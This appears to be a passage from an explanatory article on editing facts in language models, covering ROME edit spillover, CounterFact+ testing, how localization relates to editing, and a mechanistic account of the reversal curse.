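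W′x = Wx + s(x) · (v − Wk)

where s(x) measures how much x overlaps with k. For the Eiffel Tower, s is 1 and the output is exactly v. For everything else, s should be close to zero. If another subject has an s of 0.3, it receives 30% of the change.

In *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau (2022) found signs of this overlap in informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. Editing the model's answer for what "cheese" is made from also made "milk" less likely for other words, such as "cheddar". But in one test, the French word "fromage" kept its original answer. The edit spread according to how the model represents the words, which only partly matches their meaning.

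An edited fact can also affect the answer to a question about a different subject. Thibodeau cites a project in which researchers had edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". Misfiring heads could explain this. The vector at "Louvre" strongly favours "Rome", and heads that read from it could copy "Rome" to the final token. An unedited fact can have the same effect, but Chughtai and colleagues note that editing may just introduce a "loud" fact. A louder fact would add more to the sum and more easily outweigh the correct answer.

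Thibodeau also counted how often the model mentioned each city in text about the Eiffel Tower. Rome appeared much more often after the edit than Paris had before it. But the result differed when the edit moved the tower to a city other than Rome, so it is unclear how often edits are too strong.

The usual test for side effects can miss such intrusions. CounterFact checks whether an edit to one subject has changed the answers about similar subjects, but those prompts don't mention the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each test prompt. For example, after an edit that makes someone's mother tongue English, the model would read that statement before being asked for Montesquieu's native language. The added statement could lead even an unedited model to copy "English", so a fair test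 has to compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues treated their successful edits as support for the locations that causal tracing had found. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this inference is weak. A successful edit shows that changing a component can change the answer, but not that the component is necessary, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. They found that the most effective layers to edit were often not those that tracing had identified.

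This is less puzzling if tracing and editing test different things. Researchers use tracing to find the vectors that carry a fact the model already has. An edit only has to add a strong enough signal for a new answer at a point from which later layers will pass it on, and that point need not be where the model stores the original fact.

Hochman and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on their finding that the model usually has to process an entity in several layers before it can retrieve a fact. An edit may succeed because it changes a necessary step in this process, even if the fact is stored elsewhere or spread over several layers. For example, one layer could contribute part of the information that Angela Merkel speaks German, and a later layer could turn it into a form that the attention heads can read. Editing the later layer would then change the answer but not what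 the earlier layer stores.

Further tests support the idea that the steps are partly interchangeable. For about a third of the prompts in both models, Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of the normal path to the end of the alternative path and still got the right answer. Tracing cannot find a single location for a fact with so many possible routes. But the researchers did not edit either model, so their explanation of the mismatch remains a hypothesis. Editing layers on and off the minimal path for the same fact and comparing the results would test it directly.

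### The reversal curse

Edits made with ROME also work in only one direction. After Thibodeau edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it did so whenever the prompt contained the tower's name. But it answered a prompt about Rome's famous landmark with the Colosseum, and it still answered a prompt about Paris with the Eiffel Tower. When he changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her only by one of her films.

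Ordinary training can have the same limitation. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the mechanism of factual recall partly explains this, because enrichment at A's last token and the heads that read from it provide a route from A to B but not from B to A.

The associative memory described by Nichani and colleagues shows why in a simple form. Each fact adds a term u(B) e(A)ᵀ to the weight matrix, where e(A) is the input embedding of A and u(B) is the output vector of B. Multiplying this term by the two possible inputs gives

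u(B) e(A)ᵀ e(A) = u(B), if e(A) has length 1

u(B) e(A)ᵀ e(B) ≈ 0, if e(A) and e(B) are nearly perpendicular

The matrix retrieves B when given A, but almost nothing when given B. To answer in the other direction, it would need a separate term, u(A) e(B)ᵀ, which the model has to learn from text that states the fact in that order.

Real models also represent the same name differently as an input and as an output. Many modern models use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so learning to produce B as an answer does not automatically teach the model to recognise B as a subject. If a name has several tokens, the model has to merge them when reading the name but produce them one at a time when writing it.

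Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation "indirect and suggestive". They examined how models recall facts already learned in training, and did not train a model on a fact in one direction to see which components changed.
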